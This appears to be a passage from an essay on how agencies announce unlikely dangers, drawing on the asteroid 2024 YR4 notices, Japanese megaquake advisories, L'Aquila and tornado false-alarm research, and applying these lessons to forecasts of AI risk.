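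The decision was more reasonable than its outcome suggests. The 1957 influenza pandemic had cost the United States an estimated $7 billion. On money alone, a vaccine that could prevent half of such a loss would have been worth $135 million if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 4 per cent. But this calculation combines two decisions, whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject it. One member of the advisory committee had suggested manufacturing the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This would have delayed the injections, which were irreversible, and probably avoided the deaths.

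According to some accounts, the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few committee members discussed during a break whether to hold the vaccine until people began to fall ill. They rejected the idea because distribution would then take too long. In 1957, only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before the main outbreaks. The objection was to the speed of delivery, so the government could have kept the option of waiting by first paying for faster distribution.

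## How to state an unlikely danger: hazard agencies and experiments on wording

Public agencies sometimes announce dangers that they do not expect to happen. Astronomers did so in January 2025, when an asteroid had about a 1 in 77 chance of hitting the Earth. The Japanese government has done so three times since August 2024, when the chance was 1 per cent or less. In each case, the agencies had decided in advance how likely a danger had to be for them to announce it.

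### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. Early estimates were that it was 40 to 90 metres wide and might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies that NASA coordinates, issues a notice about any object wider than 10 metres with more than a 1 per cent chance of impact. On 27 January, three centres that had calculated the odds separately agreed that the chance was above 1 per cent.

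*Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) was the first notice of a possible asteroid impact that the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) had issued outside an exercise. It gave the chance of impact as 1.3 per cent and the chance of a safe pass as almost 99 per cent. It described the possible damage, which could extend 50 kilometres from the impact, and listed the regions under the asteroid's possible path. According to the notice, astronomers would keep getting new data until early April, by which time the chance of impact might reach "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely fall below 1 per cent.

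A few days later, the network's steering committee decided to issue another notice if the chance rose above 10 per cent, fell below 1 per cent, or was still above 1 per cent when the asteroid became too faint to see, according to IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025). The public could follow the figure in the meantime through updates from NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA).

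| Date in 2025 | NASA's estimate | What the agencies told the public |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.3% | An impact is unlikely, and more observations are coming |
| Early February | 2.3% | The chance is still extremely low, and may rise further or drop to nothing |
| 18 February | 3.1% | This is the highest chance NASA has recorded for an object this large |
| 19 February | 1.5% | New data have reduced the chance |
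| 20 February | 0.28% | The chance has fallen further, and observations will continue |
| 24 February | 0.004% | The asteroid poses no significant threat for the next century |

On 18 February, ESA (2025) explained why a rise in the estimated chance of impact was expected. Astronomers knew only that the asteroid would be somewhere within a certain region on the day of the possible impact. Each observation shrank that region, and as long as the Earth was still inside it, the Earth filled a larger share of it.

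Suppose the region is 100 Earths wide, which makes the chance of impact 1 per cent, and new observations rule out half of it. The chance doubles to 2 per cent if the Earth is in the remaining half and drops to zero if it is not. These outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 1 per cent. A rise to 2 per cent is therefore no reason to expect another rise. An accurate estimate of 1.3 per cent could climb to 3.1 per cent in up to four cases in ten, although only one case in 77 would end in an impact.

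The agencies asked observatories for more telescope time but did not ask the public to do anything. The group of space agencies that plans missions against asteroids decided it was too early to recommend one. The group could wait until the end of April without losing much time.

NASA commissioned Todd Borzych, an Air Force colonel on a fellowship there, to review the episode. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination*, Borzych (2025) calls the public communication generally a success. ESA had advised its partners to state the known facts, avoid speculation and point out that a 1 per cent chance of impact is also a 99 per cent chance of none. Reporters often asked why the figure kept changing. NASA at first limited its statements to avoid dramatising a danger that would probably fade, and a few outlets took this for a lack of interest. One newspaper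 redrew an amateur's map of the possible impact sites to cover several extra countries.

Borzych drew on press coverage, most of which was accurate, and on interviews with people who work on asteroid defence. The coverage is fair evidence that reporters understood the warning, but the review did not survey the public. The agencies also had an easy case, because the possible impact was almost eight years away and they had a final answer within a month.

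A threshold of 1 per cent should produce about 99 false alarms for each impact. The public has barely noticed because such alarms are rare. An astronomer at the network's February meeting estimated that an object of this size reaches a 1 per cent chance about once in 50 years. According to Borzych, two new observatories should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers can now. If notices increased in proportion, there would be one every five years, and the network might have to consider whether people were tiring of them.

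### Japan's earthquake advisories

Great earthquakes recur along the Nankai Trough, an undersea zone about 800 kilometres long off southern Japan. Some have come in pairs. In 1854 the second struck about 32 hours after the first, and the 1944 earthquake was followed by another two years later. Seismologists cannot say when the next one will come, but they know that a large earthquake makes another more likely for a while.

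Japan's government has had a warning system based on this fact since 2019. An earthquake of magnitude 8 or more at the plate boundary triggers the higher of two levels, at which people in some coastal areas should leave their homes for a week (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Review and Improvement of the Response to the First Nankai Trough Advisory*). An earthquake of at least magnitude 7 in or near the zone triggers the lower level, usually called a megaquake advisory.

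The first advisory followed an earthquake of about magnitude 7 off the island of Kyushu on 8 August 2024. A panel of experts met within an hour, and the advisory came out less than three hours after the earthquake. The odds come from a worldwide count in the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Review and Improvement Measures for the Response to the Nankai Trough Advisory* (2024). Of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, six were followed within a week by one of about magnitude 8 or larger, which is about 0.4 per cent, compared with roughly 0.1 per cent in an ordinary week. For the higher level, the count was 7 out of 103, or about 7 per cent.

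Six cases are so few that, by the usual statistical methods, they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.9 per cent, so the danger may have been nine times the usual level or hardly raised at all. The trigger also depended on where officials had drawn the zone. Temblor's *Japan's magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning* (2024) notes that after the 2011 disaster the government extended the zone south-west to Miyazaki, where the 2024 earthquake struck.

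The government asked people in more than 700 municipalities to carry on with work and travel for the week. It also asked them to check that their furniture was secured, check their food supplies and evacuation routes, agree how to contact their families, keep an emergency bag with them, and sleep ready to leave at once. No great earthquake came, and the special measures ended on 15 August.

Many people did more than the government had asked. The Korea Times (2024) reported that hotels in Kochi, one of the prefectures most at risk, lost at least 9,400 bookings worth about 140 million yen (roughly $950,000). Railways slowed their trains, some towns closed beaches or cancelled fireworks, and shoppers stocked up on food even around Tokyo, outside the area at risk. Of the 571 municipalities in the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Results of a Survey on the Response to the Nankai Trough Advisory* (2024),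 37 reported cancelling or postponing events, 30 had opened shelters and 5 had issued evacuation notices.

Someone in the prime minister's office told Jiji Press (2024) that there had been some overreaction. Other officials suspected that the prime minister had encouraged it by calling off a foreign trip at the last minute while his government was telling people to carry on as usual. The holidaymakers are harder to fault, because a family that could easily go to the mountains instead gave up little to avoid a week on a low-lying coast. The cancelled bookings were worth about 15,000 yen each, and the loss fell mainly on the hotels, whose owners had no say in the cancellations.

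The official review concluded that the main problem was confusion about what the advisory meant. More than 80 per cent of municipalities knew of the system, but only about 20 per cent said they fully understood it. People found it hard to tell how the advised precautions differed from those they should take all the time. Businesses operating in several towns complained that each town had responded differently.

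The Cabinet Office decided to hold a joint press conference with the weather agency after any future advisory. Officials would present the raised odds alongside the usual odds, use diagrams to show what people should do differently, and warn against hoarding and false rumours. When an advisory ended, they would stress that the danger remained. The government published a collection of local responses in June 2025 and revised its guidelines that August.

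These improvements also apply to a similar system for northern Japan, which began in December 2022. In March 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off that coast two days before the magnitude 9.0 earthquake and tsunami that killed more than 22,000 people. The northern system's first advisory came on 8 December 2025, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, and its second on 20 April 2026, after one of magnitude 7.7. AP's *Earthquake sets off brief tsunami alert and a megaquake advisory* (2026) reported that officials put the chance of a megaquake in the next week or so at 1 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent in normal times. They told residents of 182 towns that this was not a prediction, and asked them to check their shelters and emergency bags while continuing their daily lives.

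No megaquake happened during any of the three week-long advisories. That is hardly evidence against the stated odds, because under those odds there was about a 98 per cent chance that none would happen.

### The reassurance at L'Aquila

Officials in the Italian city of L'Aquila faced a similar situation in 2009, but one of them told the public there was no danger. Small earthquakes had shaken the area for months, and a local technician had frightened people by claiming he could predict a large one from radon gas. On 31 March the national commission on major risks, a panel of experts that advises the government, met in the city. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said a large earthquake like the one in 1703 was unlikely in the short term, though nobody could completely rule it out.

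Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, said in a television interview shortly before the meeting that scientists had assured him there was no danger, because the small shocks were releasing energy. He agreed with the interviewer that people could relax over a glass of wine. In the early hours of 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

The claim about energy was wrong, because small shocks release far too little energy to prevent a large earthquake, and a cluster of them makes one slightly more likely. The chance was still low, probably well below 1 per cent for the following week. In *Are short-term evacuations warranted?* (2010), van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi compared the costs with the risk and concluded that an evacuation would not have been justified. But many local families traditionally left their houses after a strong tremor,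 and relatives of the dead later testified that the reassurance had persuaded some of the victims to stay indoors that night. A notice saying that a large earthquake was improbable but somewhat more likely than usual would have been accurate, and would have given these families no reason to drop the habit.

In October 2012 an Italian court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison. The judge faulted them for assessing the earthquake risk superficially and giving false reassurance. The judge did not claim that anyone could have predicted the earthquake, though people often say that Italy jailed scientists for failing to predict it. An appeals court acquitted the six experts in November 2014. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths, but reduced his sentence to two years and suspended it. Italy's highest court confirmed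 these decisions a year later.

### What the routine warnings have in common

The asteroid notice and the Japanese advisories share five features, none of which De Bernardinis's statement had.

| Feature | Asteroid 2024 YR4 | Nankai Trough, 2024 | Northern Japan, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fixed in advance | Chance of impact above 1%, object wider than 10 metres | Earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in or near the zone | Earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in or near the zone |
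| Number | 1.3%, later as high as 3.1% | About 0.4%, against 0.1% usually | 1%, against 0.1% usually |
| Time window | A single day in 2032 | One week | One week |
| Proportionate request | More observations, and nothing from the public | Check supplies and routes, be ready to leave, carry on | The same |
| Scheduled update | At 10%, below 1%, or at the end of visibility | End of the week | End of the week |

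Deciding in advance what will trigger an announcement is especially useful because officials under pressure have reasons to speak too soon or too late. In L'Aquila, they wanted to calm people whom an amateur had frightened. A rule also makes it clearer that the announcement is routine. A magnitude 7 earthquake in the specified area leads to an advisory whether or not the minister is worried, so people don't need to wonder whether he knows something they don't.

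What officials ask people to do has to match the probability of the danger. At 0.4 per cent, packing a bag easily passes the cost–loss test for someone who lives near the shore, while closing a region's businesses for a week probably fails it. The 2024 advisory contained a suitable request, but officials hadn't explained it well enough beforehand, so people had to invent their own responses. Some members of the government's working group thought this was partly unavoidable, since nobody knows when the earthquake will come and each person must decide what to do.

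### "Unlikely" and "a chance"

Psychologists have found that two phrases can convey the same probability and still lead to opposite decisions. In *The directionality of verbal probability expressions* (1999), Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun asked three groups of about 30 students each whether a woman with recurring headaches should try a new treatment. About nine in ten recommended it in the group told there was "some possibility" it would help, compared with a third in the group told this was "quite uncertain" and nearly six in ten in the group told the probability was about 30 to 35 per cent. Yet people gave the two verbal phrases much the same numerical meaning.

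Teigen and Brun explain that such phrases have a direction. "Some possibility" and "a chance" make people think of reasons why the event might happen, while "uncertain" and "unlikely" make them think of reasons why it might not. A forecaster who says there is a chance of dangerous AI within three years and another who says it is unlikely may have the same probability in mind, yet leave their listeners inclined to act very differently. The exact percentages mean little because the groups were small and the students were choosing for an imaginary patient, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

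Another drawback of "unlikely" is that people often use it for things that never happen. Teigen and his colleagues showed people a range of outcomes, such as the battery lives of a sample of laptops, and asked them to complete a sentence about an unlikely result. Many chose a value longer than any in the sample. Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark found the same tendency in four experiments on natural hazards, reported in *Understanding 'unlikely (20% likelihood)' or '20% likelihood (unlikely)' outcomes* (2018). Putting a number in brackets after the word did not remove the tendency, and they advised caution about that format, although climate scientists and others had recommended it. Jenkins and Harris later found that the direction of a phrase also affects how credible the speaker seems once people know what happened.

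Adding numbers does help with a different problem, which is that people interpret the same phrase in widely different ways. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, David Budescu and colleagues (2014) gave people in 24 countries sentences from climate reports containing phrases such as "very unlikely", which the IPCC uses for chances below 10 per cent. On average, people's interpretations were much closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. They were closer to the intended meanings when the sentence itself included the numerical range.

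A number printed after "unlikely" tells people roughly how likely the event is, but they may already have taken the word to mean that they can disregard it. This would explain both results. It seems safer to put the number first and to give the chances both that the event will happen and that it won't, as the asteroid network did with its 1.3 and 99 per cent.

A number can still mislead if people don't know what it refers to. In *"A 30% chance of rain tomorrow"* (2005), Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked roughly 750 pedestrians in five cities what such a forecast means. It means that it rains on about three in ten of the days with that forecast. Most people in New York chose this meaning, but in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan the most common answer was that it would rain for 30 per cent of the time. A forecast about AI leaves more room for confusion. "A 20 per cent chance of AGI by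 2029" might refer to the first private demonstration or to widespread use, and people might take it to mean in 2029 or at any time before then.

Comparisons with the usual risk can mislead as well. In 1995 British officials warned that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk had risen from about 1 to 2 women in 7,000, but many women heard only that it had doubled and stopped taking the pill. Researchers later linked the scare to roughly 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. Describing the danger in the northern Japanese advisories as "ten times the usual risk" would have been accurate but frightening. Officials gave both percentages, which let people see that the danger had grown but was still small.

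### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Officials often keep uncertainty to themselves because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, 5,780 participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read in words that the true value might be higher or lower.

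People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in their source fell only slightly. Verbal statements of uncertainty caused most of the fall, while numerical ranges had little or no effect. This is good evidence against the fear that any admission of doubt destroys trust. But the figures described the present or the past, and most came from established bodies that readers knew. People may respond differently to a little-known group's forecast of something that has never happened.

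Some later work suggests that how people respond to stated uncertainty depends on the kind of uncertainty. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice compared the results of 48 studies in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020). Error ranges and probabilities usually had neutral or positive effects, while reports that experts disagreed usually had negative ones.

In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Lauren Howe and colleagues showed a representative sample of Americans a forecast of sea-level rise. Adding the best and worst cases to the main estimate increased people's trust in the scientists, but adding only the worst case did not. The increase disappeared when the text also said that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to quantify the full effects.

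These two findings are a problem for AI forecasters, because experts disagree and much of the uncertainty cannot be quantified. Leaving out the disagreement would probably make a forecast more persuasive, but it would also mislead people about how much anyone knows. It would be better to present the disagreement as a range of estimates, which people may treat more as an error range than as a quarrel. Howe's result suggests that the range should include late dates as well as early ones. None of these studies tested that format on AI forecasts, so this advice is only a reasonable guess.

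### Which features carry over to AI

The asteroid's odds came from the laws of motion and more than 500 observations, and the Japanese odds came from counting past earthquakes. People forecasting dangers from AI have neither an agreed model nor a record of similar events. This matters most when giving a numerical probability. When the asteroid's odds peaked, the three centres' estimates were 2.3, 2.8 and 3.1 per cent, close enough that nobody needed to choose between them. Estimates for AI are much further apart, as the 2022 forecasting tournament showed. Anyone who publishes a single percentage for AI therefore needs to state whose judgment it is and show the spread of other estimates beside it.

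Warnings about AI also lack a baseline. Japanese officials can compare this week's risk with that of an ordinary week, but there is no ordinary rate at which AI automates its own research. The nearest substitute is the same forecaster's earlier estimate. If a group's estimate of the chance that this happens in the next three years has risen from 10 to 20 per cent since last year, people learn that something has changed and can ask what.

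A fixed trigger for warnings can be only partly adapted to AI. A group could promise to issue a warning whenever it puts the chance of a certain event within three years above 20 per cent, but the same people would set the threshold and produce the estimate, so someone keen to warn could nudge the figure from 19 to 21. The asteroid network avoids this problem because separate centres have to agree. An AI trigger could use the median estimate of a panel whose members the organisers choose in advance, or a measurable result, such as an AI system completing research projects of a given length without help. The measurable result is harder to manipulate but may be a weaker indicator of danger, just as a magnitude 7 earthquake is usually not followed by a larger one.

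A warning about AI needs a longer time window than an earthquake advisory, and the end of that window is a weaker sign that the danger has passed. An earthquake advisory can reasonably lapse after a week because the added risk of a second earthquake fades quickly, whereas the chance of harm from AI may be as high in the fourth year as in the first. A forecaster can borrow the Japanese closing message, which reminds people that the danger remains, but should also give this reminder at the start so that it doesn't sound like an excuse later.

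Proportionate requests carry over well to warnings about AI, because they depend more on a measure's burden and what it prevents than on the exact odds. But households can take few precautions against AI that are as simple as packing a bag. Most useful precautions, such as monitoring and contingency plans, are for governments and companies. If a public warning asks for nothing in particular, people will choose their own response, as the travellers and shoppers did in Japan, and for some that could mean giving up a degree or a pension. The forecaster should therefore say which drastic steps the estimate does not justify.

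Scheduled updates are the easiest feature to copy, and the AI Futures Project already revises its dates regularly. But these updates are unlikely to settle the question as they did for the asteroid, whose chance of impact had to end up near zero or near 100%.

A notice that combined these features might read as follows, with invented figures:

"We think there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will automate its own research by the end of 2029, and an 80 per cent chance that it will not. This is our judgment, and other informed forecasters give estimates from 3 to 50 per cent. A year ago our estimate was 15 per cent. If it does not happen by the end of 2029, we will still expect it later. We ask the government to monitor how much AI companies have automated their own research, and to agree on a contingency plan. We do not think this estimate is a reason to leave a job or a course of study. We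 will publish our next estimate in January, or earlier if it rises above 30 per cent."

The notice is duller than a story with a year in its title, and fewer people would read it. A group that wants attention can still publish the story if it puts the notice on the story's first page rather than behind a link.

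## What happens when the danger does not come

A forecaster who warns of an early danger that has a 20 per cent chance should expect it not to come four times in five. People may then blame the forecaster, and they may also pay less attention to the next warning, whoever gives it. The formula for the warning threshold includes both effects in K, the loss of credibility. Fear of blame helps explain why people with something useful to say keep quiet. Lost attention is the better reason to hold back, because it harms everyone a later warning could have protected, while blame falls on the person who spoke.

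### The fear of blame

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people are reluctant to warn of unlikely but very large dangers because they expect blame if nothing happens. In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts in biological risk who saw a 5 per cent chance that a new and extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years and, without a vaccine, kill millions of people. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm, but the money would be wasted if the virus never emerged. Half the participants read that a warning would carry their names, and half that it would be anonymous. The researchers told everyone that decision makers would take the warning seriously.

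Fear of blame made participants less willing to warn. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 among those who had to give their names and 5.25 among the others. Worry about blame averaged 4.12 in the first group and 2.90 in the second. Even those who had to give their names leaned towards warning on average, scoring above the middle of the scale. The vaccine was clearly worth buying. If the virus would kill 2 million people, a 5 per cent chance of it means 100,000 expected deaths. Each death prevented would then cost $100,000, while American agencies usually value preventing one at around $10 million or more.

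Another study tested whether people fear blame more when the danger is unlikely. In it, 539 Americans imagined warning society about a storm that had either a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 per cent chance of killing 1 million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same for both. Participants then rated how willing they would be to give up a quarter of a month's income to give the warning anonymously. Average willingness was higher for the unlikely storm (3.67 against 3.24), and so was fear of blame (4.39 against 3.65). The 381 participants in a Chinese version were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whichever storm they imagined.

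The researchers had to change the size of the danger along with its probability to keep the expected harm equal, so the size of the danger may explain part of the difference. Someone who announces that 100 million people could die may expect ridicule whatever odds they give.

The same pattern appeared among people who might have to give such warnings. Caviola and colleagues asked 498 elected local policymakers in the United States to imagine warning the public in a newspaper article about a threat to their municipality's revenue. The threat was either a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million or a 99 per cent chance of losing $1 million. The policymakers leaned more towards anonymity when the loss was unlikely, though the averages on a 5-point scale were close, at 3.87 and 4.14. The team also asked 500 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences about warning of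 risks from advanced AI over the next five years. They worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but major risk than of a likely but moderate one (3.56 against 2.96), although the question described the two as equally important to prepare for.

The effects are modest, and most of the studies used imagined scenarios in which nobody's reputation was at stake. The fear of blame could be stronger in someone who has to face real headlines and colleagues, but an expert who has spent years studying a danger may also care more about it than a participant does. The studies are good evidence that fear of blame discourages warnings, but they don't show how many real warnings it has prevented.

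People were much more willing to warn of an unlikely danger when somebody else had already done so, because they would share any blame. In a simulation by Caviola and colleagues, this could set off a cascade, in which the people who thought the danger most likely spoke first and made it easier for others to follow. This would bring more people into the discussion, but if the first speakers' estimates turned out to be too high, the public might dismiss the more careful warnings that came later.

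One remedy is an official system that publishes experts' estimates, arguments and qualifications but keeps their names secret. This would remove much of the personal risk, but the public could check an expert's track record only if the system gave each expert a lasting pseudonym. Institutions could also regularly ask experts to list the dangers they see, including unlikely ones, because answering a routine question carries less personal risk than volunteering a warning.

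### Judging a warning by its outcome

The participants were right to expect blame. Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by its outcome and not by what was known when it was made. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had people read about a doctor who recommended a heart operation with a known risk of death. People rated the decision as worse if the patient died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions. Caviola and colleagues tested judges and lawyers, who also considered a decision to warn less justifiable if the danger had not materialised. This is troubling because courts have to decide, as they did after the L'Aquila earthquake, whether officials acted reasonably.

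Some loss of trust after a false alarm is justified, because the outcome is evidence about the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster announces a 20 per cent chance of a danger, and a reader thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be right or to be an alarmist, in which case the true chance is 2 per cent. If the danger comes, the probability that the forecaster was right rises from 50 to 91 per cent. If it does not come, that probability falls only to 45 per cent (0.80 divided by the sum of 0.80 and 0.98), so a reader who loses much more trust than that is overreacting.

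In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner observe that people treat any forecast above one half as a "yes" and any forecast below it as a "no". If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain and the day stays dry, people conclude that the forecast was wrong, although three in ten such days should be dry.

If a forecast is judged by which side of 50 per cent it falls on, a forecast of 30 per cent should count as right when the danger does not come. People often count it as wrong anyway, because they remember the alarm and forget the number. If the danger does come, they can use the same number to accuse the forecaster of having said it would not. Forecasters can protect themselves with phrases such as "a serious possibility", which nobody can score, but then people who need to decide what to do learn less.

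Clearly stating the odds seems to help. In another of their studies, Caviola and colleagues asked people to judge someone who had warned of a danger that did not come. People found the warner more trustworthy and less blameworthy when the warner had said how likely the danger was. Participants were also more willing to warn when there was objective evidence that anyone could see, such as an asteroid in the sky. AI forecasters rarely have such evidence, so they depend more on stating the odds.

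Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their forecasts, argues in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* that people have come to treat a single warning that does not come true as shameful. Like Roulston and Smith, she thinks a shepherd should accept many false alarms to prevent one loss. But she recognises that this could excuse an alarmist indefinitely, since every false alarm would be consistent with a low probability of danger. She proposes collecting people's predictions and scoring them over time.

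Warnings are harder to score when they change what happens. As one commenter on Grace's essay noted, if people heed a correct warning and prevent the disaster, the warning can look like a false alarm. A scorer would then have to estimate what would have happened without the precautions, and people who disagreed about the danger beforehand would probably disagree about that too.

Failing to warn can also damage a reputation. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* contrasts the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in Guadeloupe with several failures to warn. No major eruption followed the evacuation, but later assessments found it justified. The failures, which drew lasting criticism, included Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, where a 1985 eruption sent mudflows through the town of Armero and killed more than 20,000 people. These few chosen cases cannot show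 how often people forgive false alarms, but they do show that forecasters may lose more trust by staying silent than by warning.

### Tornado warnings and what people do next

American tornado warnings are the best place to look for evidence that false alarms make people pay less attention, because there are many warnings and about three in four are false. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. Its warnings therefore come true about as often as warnings of a danger with a 25 per cent probability would. The share of warnings that are false, called the false-alarm ratio, differs from place to place, so researchers can compare how people respond where it is high and where it is low.

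The best-known comparison is *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter. They analysed American tornadoes from 1986 onwards and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, after allowing for the tornado's strength, the length of notice and other factors. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher when that share was higher by one standard deviation (a typical difference between areas).

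Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and short notice did about equal harm, so forecasters could not expect to save lives simply by warning more or less often. The harm from false alarms is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to warn early, but it does not favour waiting until a danger is as likely as not. The finding suggests that a threshold that produced three false alarms for each tornado was roughly right. But forecasters later adopted a higher threshold, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reported, and Simmons told the newspaper that he saw merit in reducing false alarms.

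Casualties are only an indirect measure of attention to warnings. Simmons and Sutter did not know whether the people who died had ignored a warning, not received it or had nowhere safe to go. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from other areas in ways not recorded in the available data, such as how well radar detects small tornadoes there.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, measured behaviour more directly by telephoning households within weeks of a tornado or tornado warning in their county. They completed 804 interviews after 17 weather events. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves, and specifically less likely to have taken shelter. For each 10-point rise in the ratio, the odds of taking any protective action fell by about 18 per cent. If 60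 per cent of people would otherwise have acted, this would reduce the share to 55 per cent.

But people did not seem to know how many false alarms they had received. Nearly two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a 10-point scale, although most areas had false alarm ratios above 50 per cent. Their ratings were not clearly related to the actual ratio or to what they did. They also disagreed about what a false alarm was. About 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted, while 35 per cent described a warning given without good reason, and a few of these spoke of being lied to.

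Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on later warnings. The actual share of warnings that were false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they reported taking action after a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action. On average, participants estimated that 39 per cent of warnings were false alarms, but the actual average in their counties was about 87 per cent.

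Lim and colleagues also asked how people would respond to a future warning after a false alarm. About 58 per cent agreed that they would be more likely to listen and follow directions, 38 per cent that they would second-guess the warning, and 55 per cent that they would look for more information before acting. These groups overlap. Participants said they mostly felt relief and gratitude when no tornado came, and they reported no more anger than during the warning itself. Lim and colleagues conclude that forecasters who are undecided whether to issue a warning should issue it.

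### Why the studies disagree

Chance alone does not easily explain the difference. By the usual margins of error, the data from Trainor and colleagues show the odds of acting falling by at least 6 per cent for each 10-point rise in the ratio. The two sets of data from Lim and colleagues are consistent with a fall of at most 3 per cent in one and 6 per cent in the other. These ranges barely meet, and only where the effect is small.

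The margins of error for the telephone study are probably too narrow, however. Everyone interviewed after the same event lived in the same county and so had the same false-alarm ratio. There were 804 people but only 17 events, so something else about a few of the counties could have produced the result. For example, people in a county where the latest storm was weak would have had less reason to shelter, however many earlier warnings had been false alarms. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the finding. Only 11 per cent of the households they tried to reach took part, and almost a third of the participants were over 65.

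In the online surveys, nearly a third of the participants lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false, and most of the others lived where a high proportion of warnings were false. The effect of false alarms is hard to detect when almost everyone receives so many. The surveys also relied on people's memories of what they had done, perhaps long before, and people may remember themselves as more careful than they were.

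Memory may explain the odd finding about perceived false alarms. Someone who spends an hour in a cupboard while no tornado comes has reason to remember the false alarm, while someone who ignored the warning may forget it. Taking shelter would then make false alarms seem more common, even if false alarms did not make people more likely to take shelter.

Research on other hazards is mixed as well. Trainor and colleagues cite several studies that found people no less responsive after false alarms about hurricanes and floods. They also cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and colleagues, which found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced people's trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust had weaker intentions to respond. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, disaster researcher Sarah DeYoung said that false alarms had made some communities more vigilant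 and others less so.

The article's main example is Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people below a dam in Washington state. In July 2020, a siren and a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed and told everyone to leave. A crew had set off the alarm by accident. Seven more false alarms followed over the next four years. Each time the mayor drove to the evacuation site, nobody else came. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Others, including the director of the local senior centre, said they were better prepared.

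Carnation shows how badly trust can suffer, but its alarms differed from a reasonable warning about an uncertain danger. The recording falsely said that the dam had failed, when nothing about the dam had changed. A forecaster who gives a 20 per cent chance of an event that does not then happen has not said anything false, although some people may treat the forecast and the false alarm as equally wrong.

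### False alarms with a probability attached

Unlike surveys, experiments can control how many false alarms people receive. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. Salting cost money, but not salting brought a large penalty if the roads froze. A computer advised them whether to salt, and it gave some groups more false alarms than others.

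PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports that, among 354 participants, more false alarms had a moderate effect in making people less likely to follow the advice. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but giving people the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions. This suggests that when a danger is less likely than not, forecasters can protect trust better by stating its probability than by somewhat raising the threshold for a warning.

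A similar experiment, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared plain recommendations with probabilities. Plain recommendations were better at persuading people to carry on as usual when that was the right choice, while probabilities were better at persuading them to take precautions. False alarms did more to weaken a plain instruction to take precautions, because it sounded certain. Giving both the recommendation and the probability kept most of the advantages of each. Explaining how the risk had led to the recommendation, without giving the probability, was not an adequate substitute.

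Missed events can reduce trust too. Nautilus describes an online experiment in which participants received ten seasonal forecasts and could spend points on protection against extreme weather. Those who received frequent false alarms spent less on protection than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, even when the forecast was for a safe season, because they no longer believed it.

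These experiments gave participants small stakes and many rounds. They could see within minutes how often the advice was right, whereas people who hear a forecast about AI may wait years and then see a single outcome. Participants also had only one adviser, while the public hears about AI from many people and may blame all of them for one person's false alarm.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

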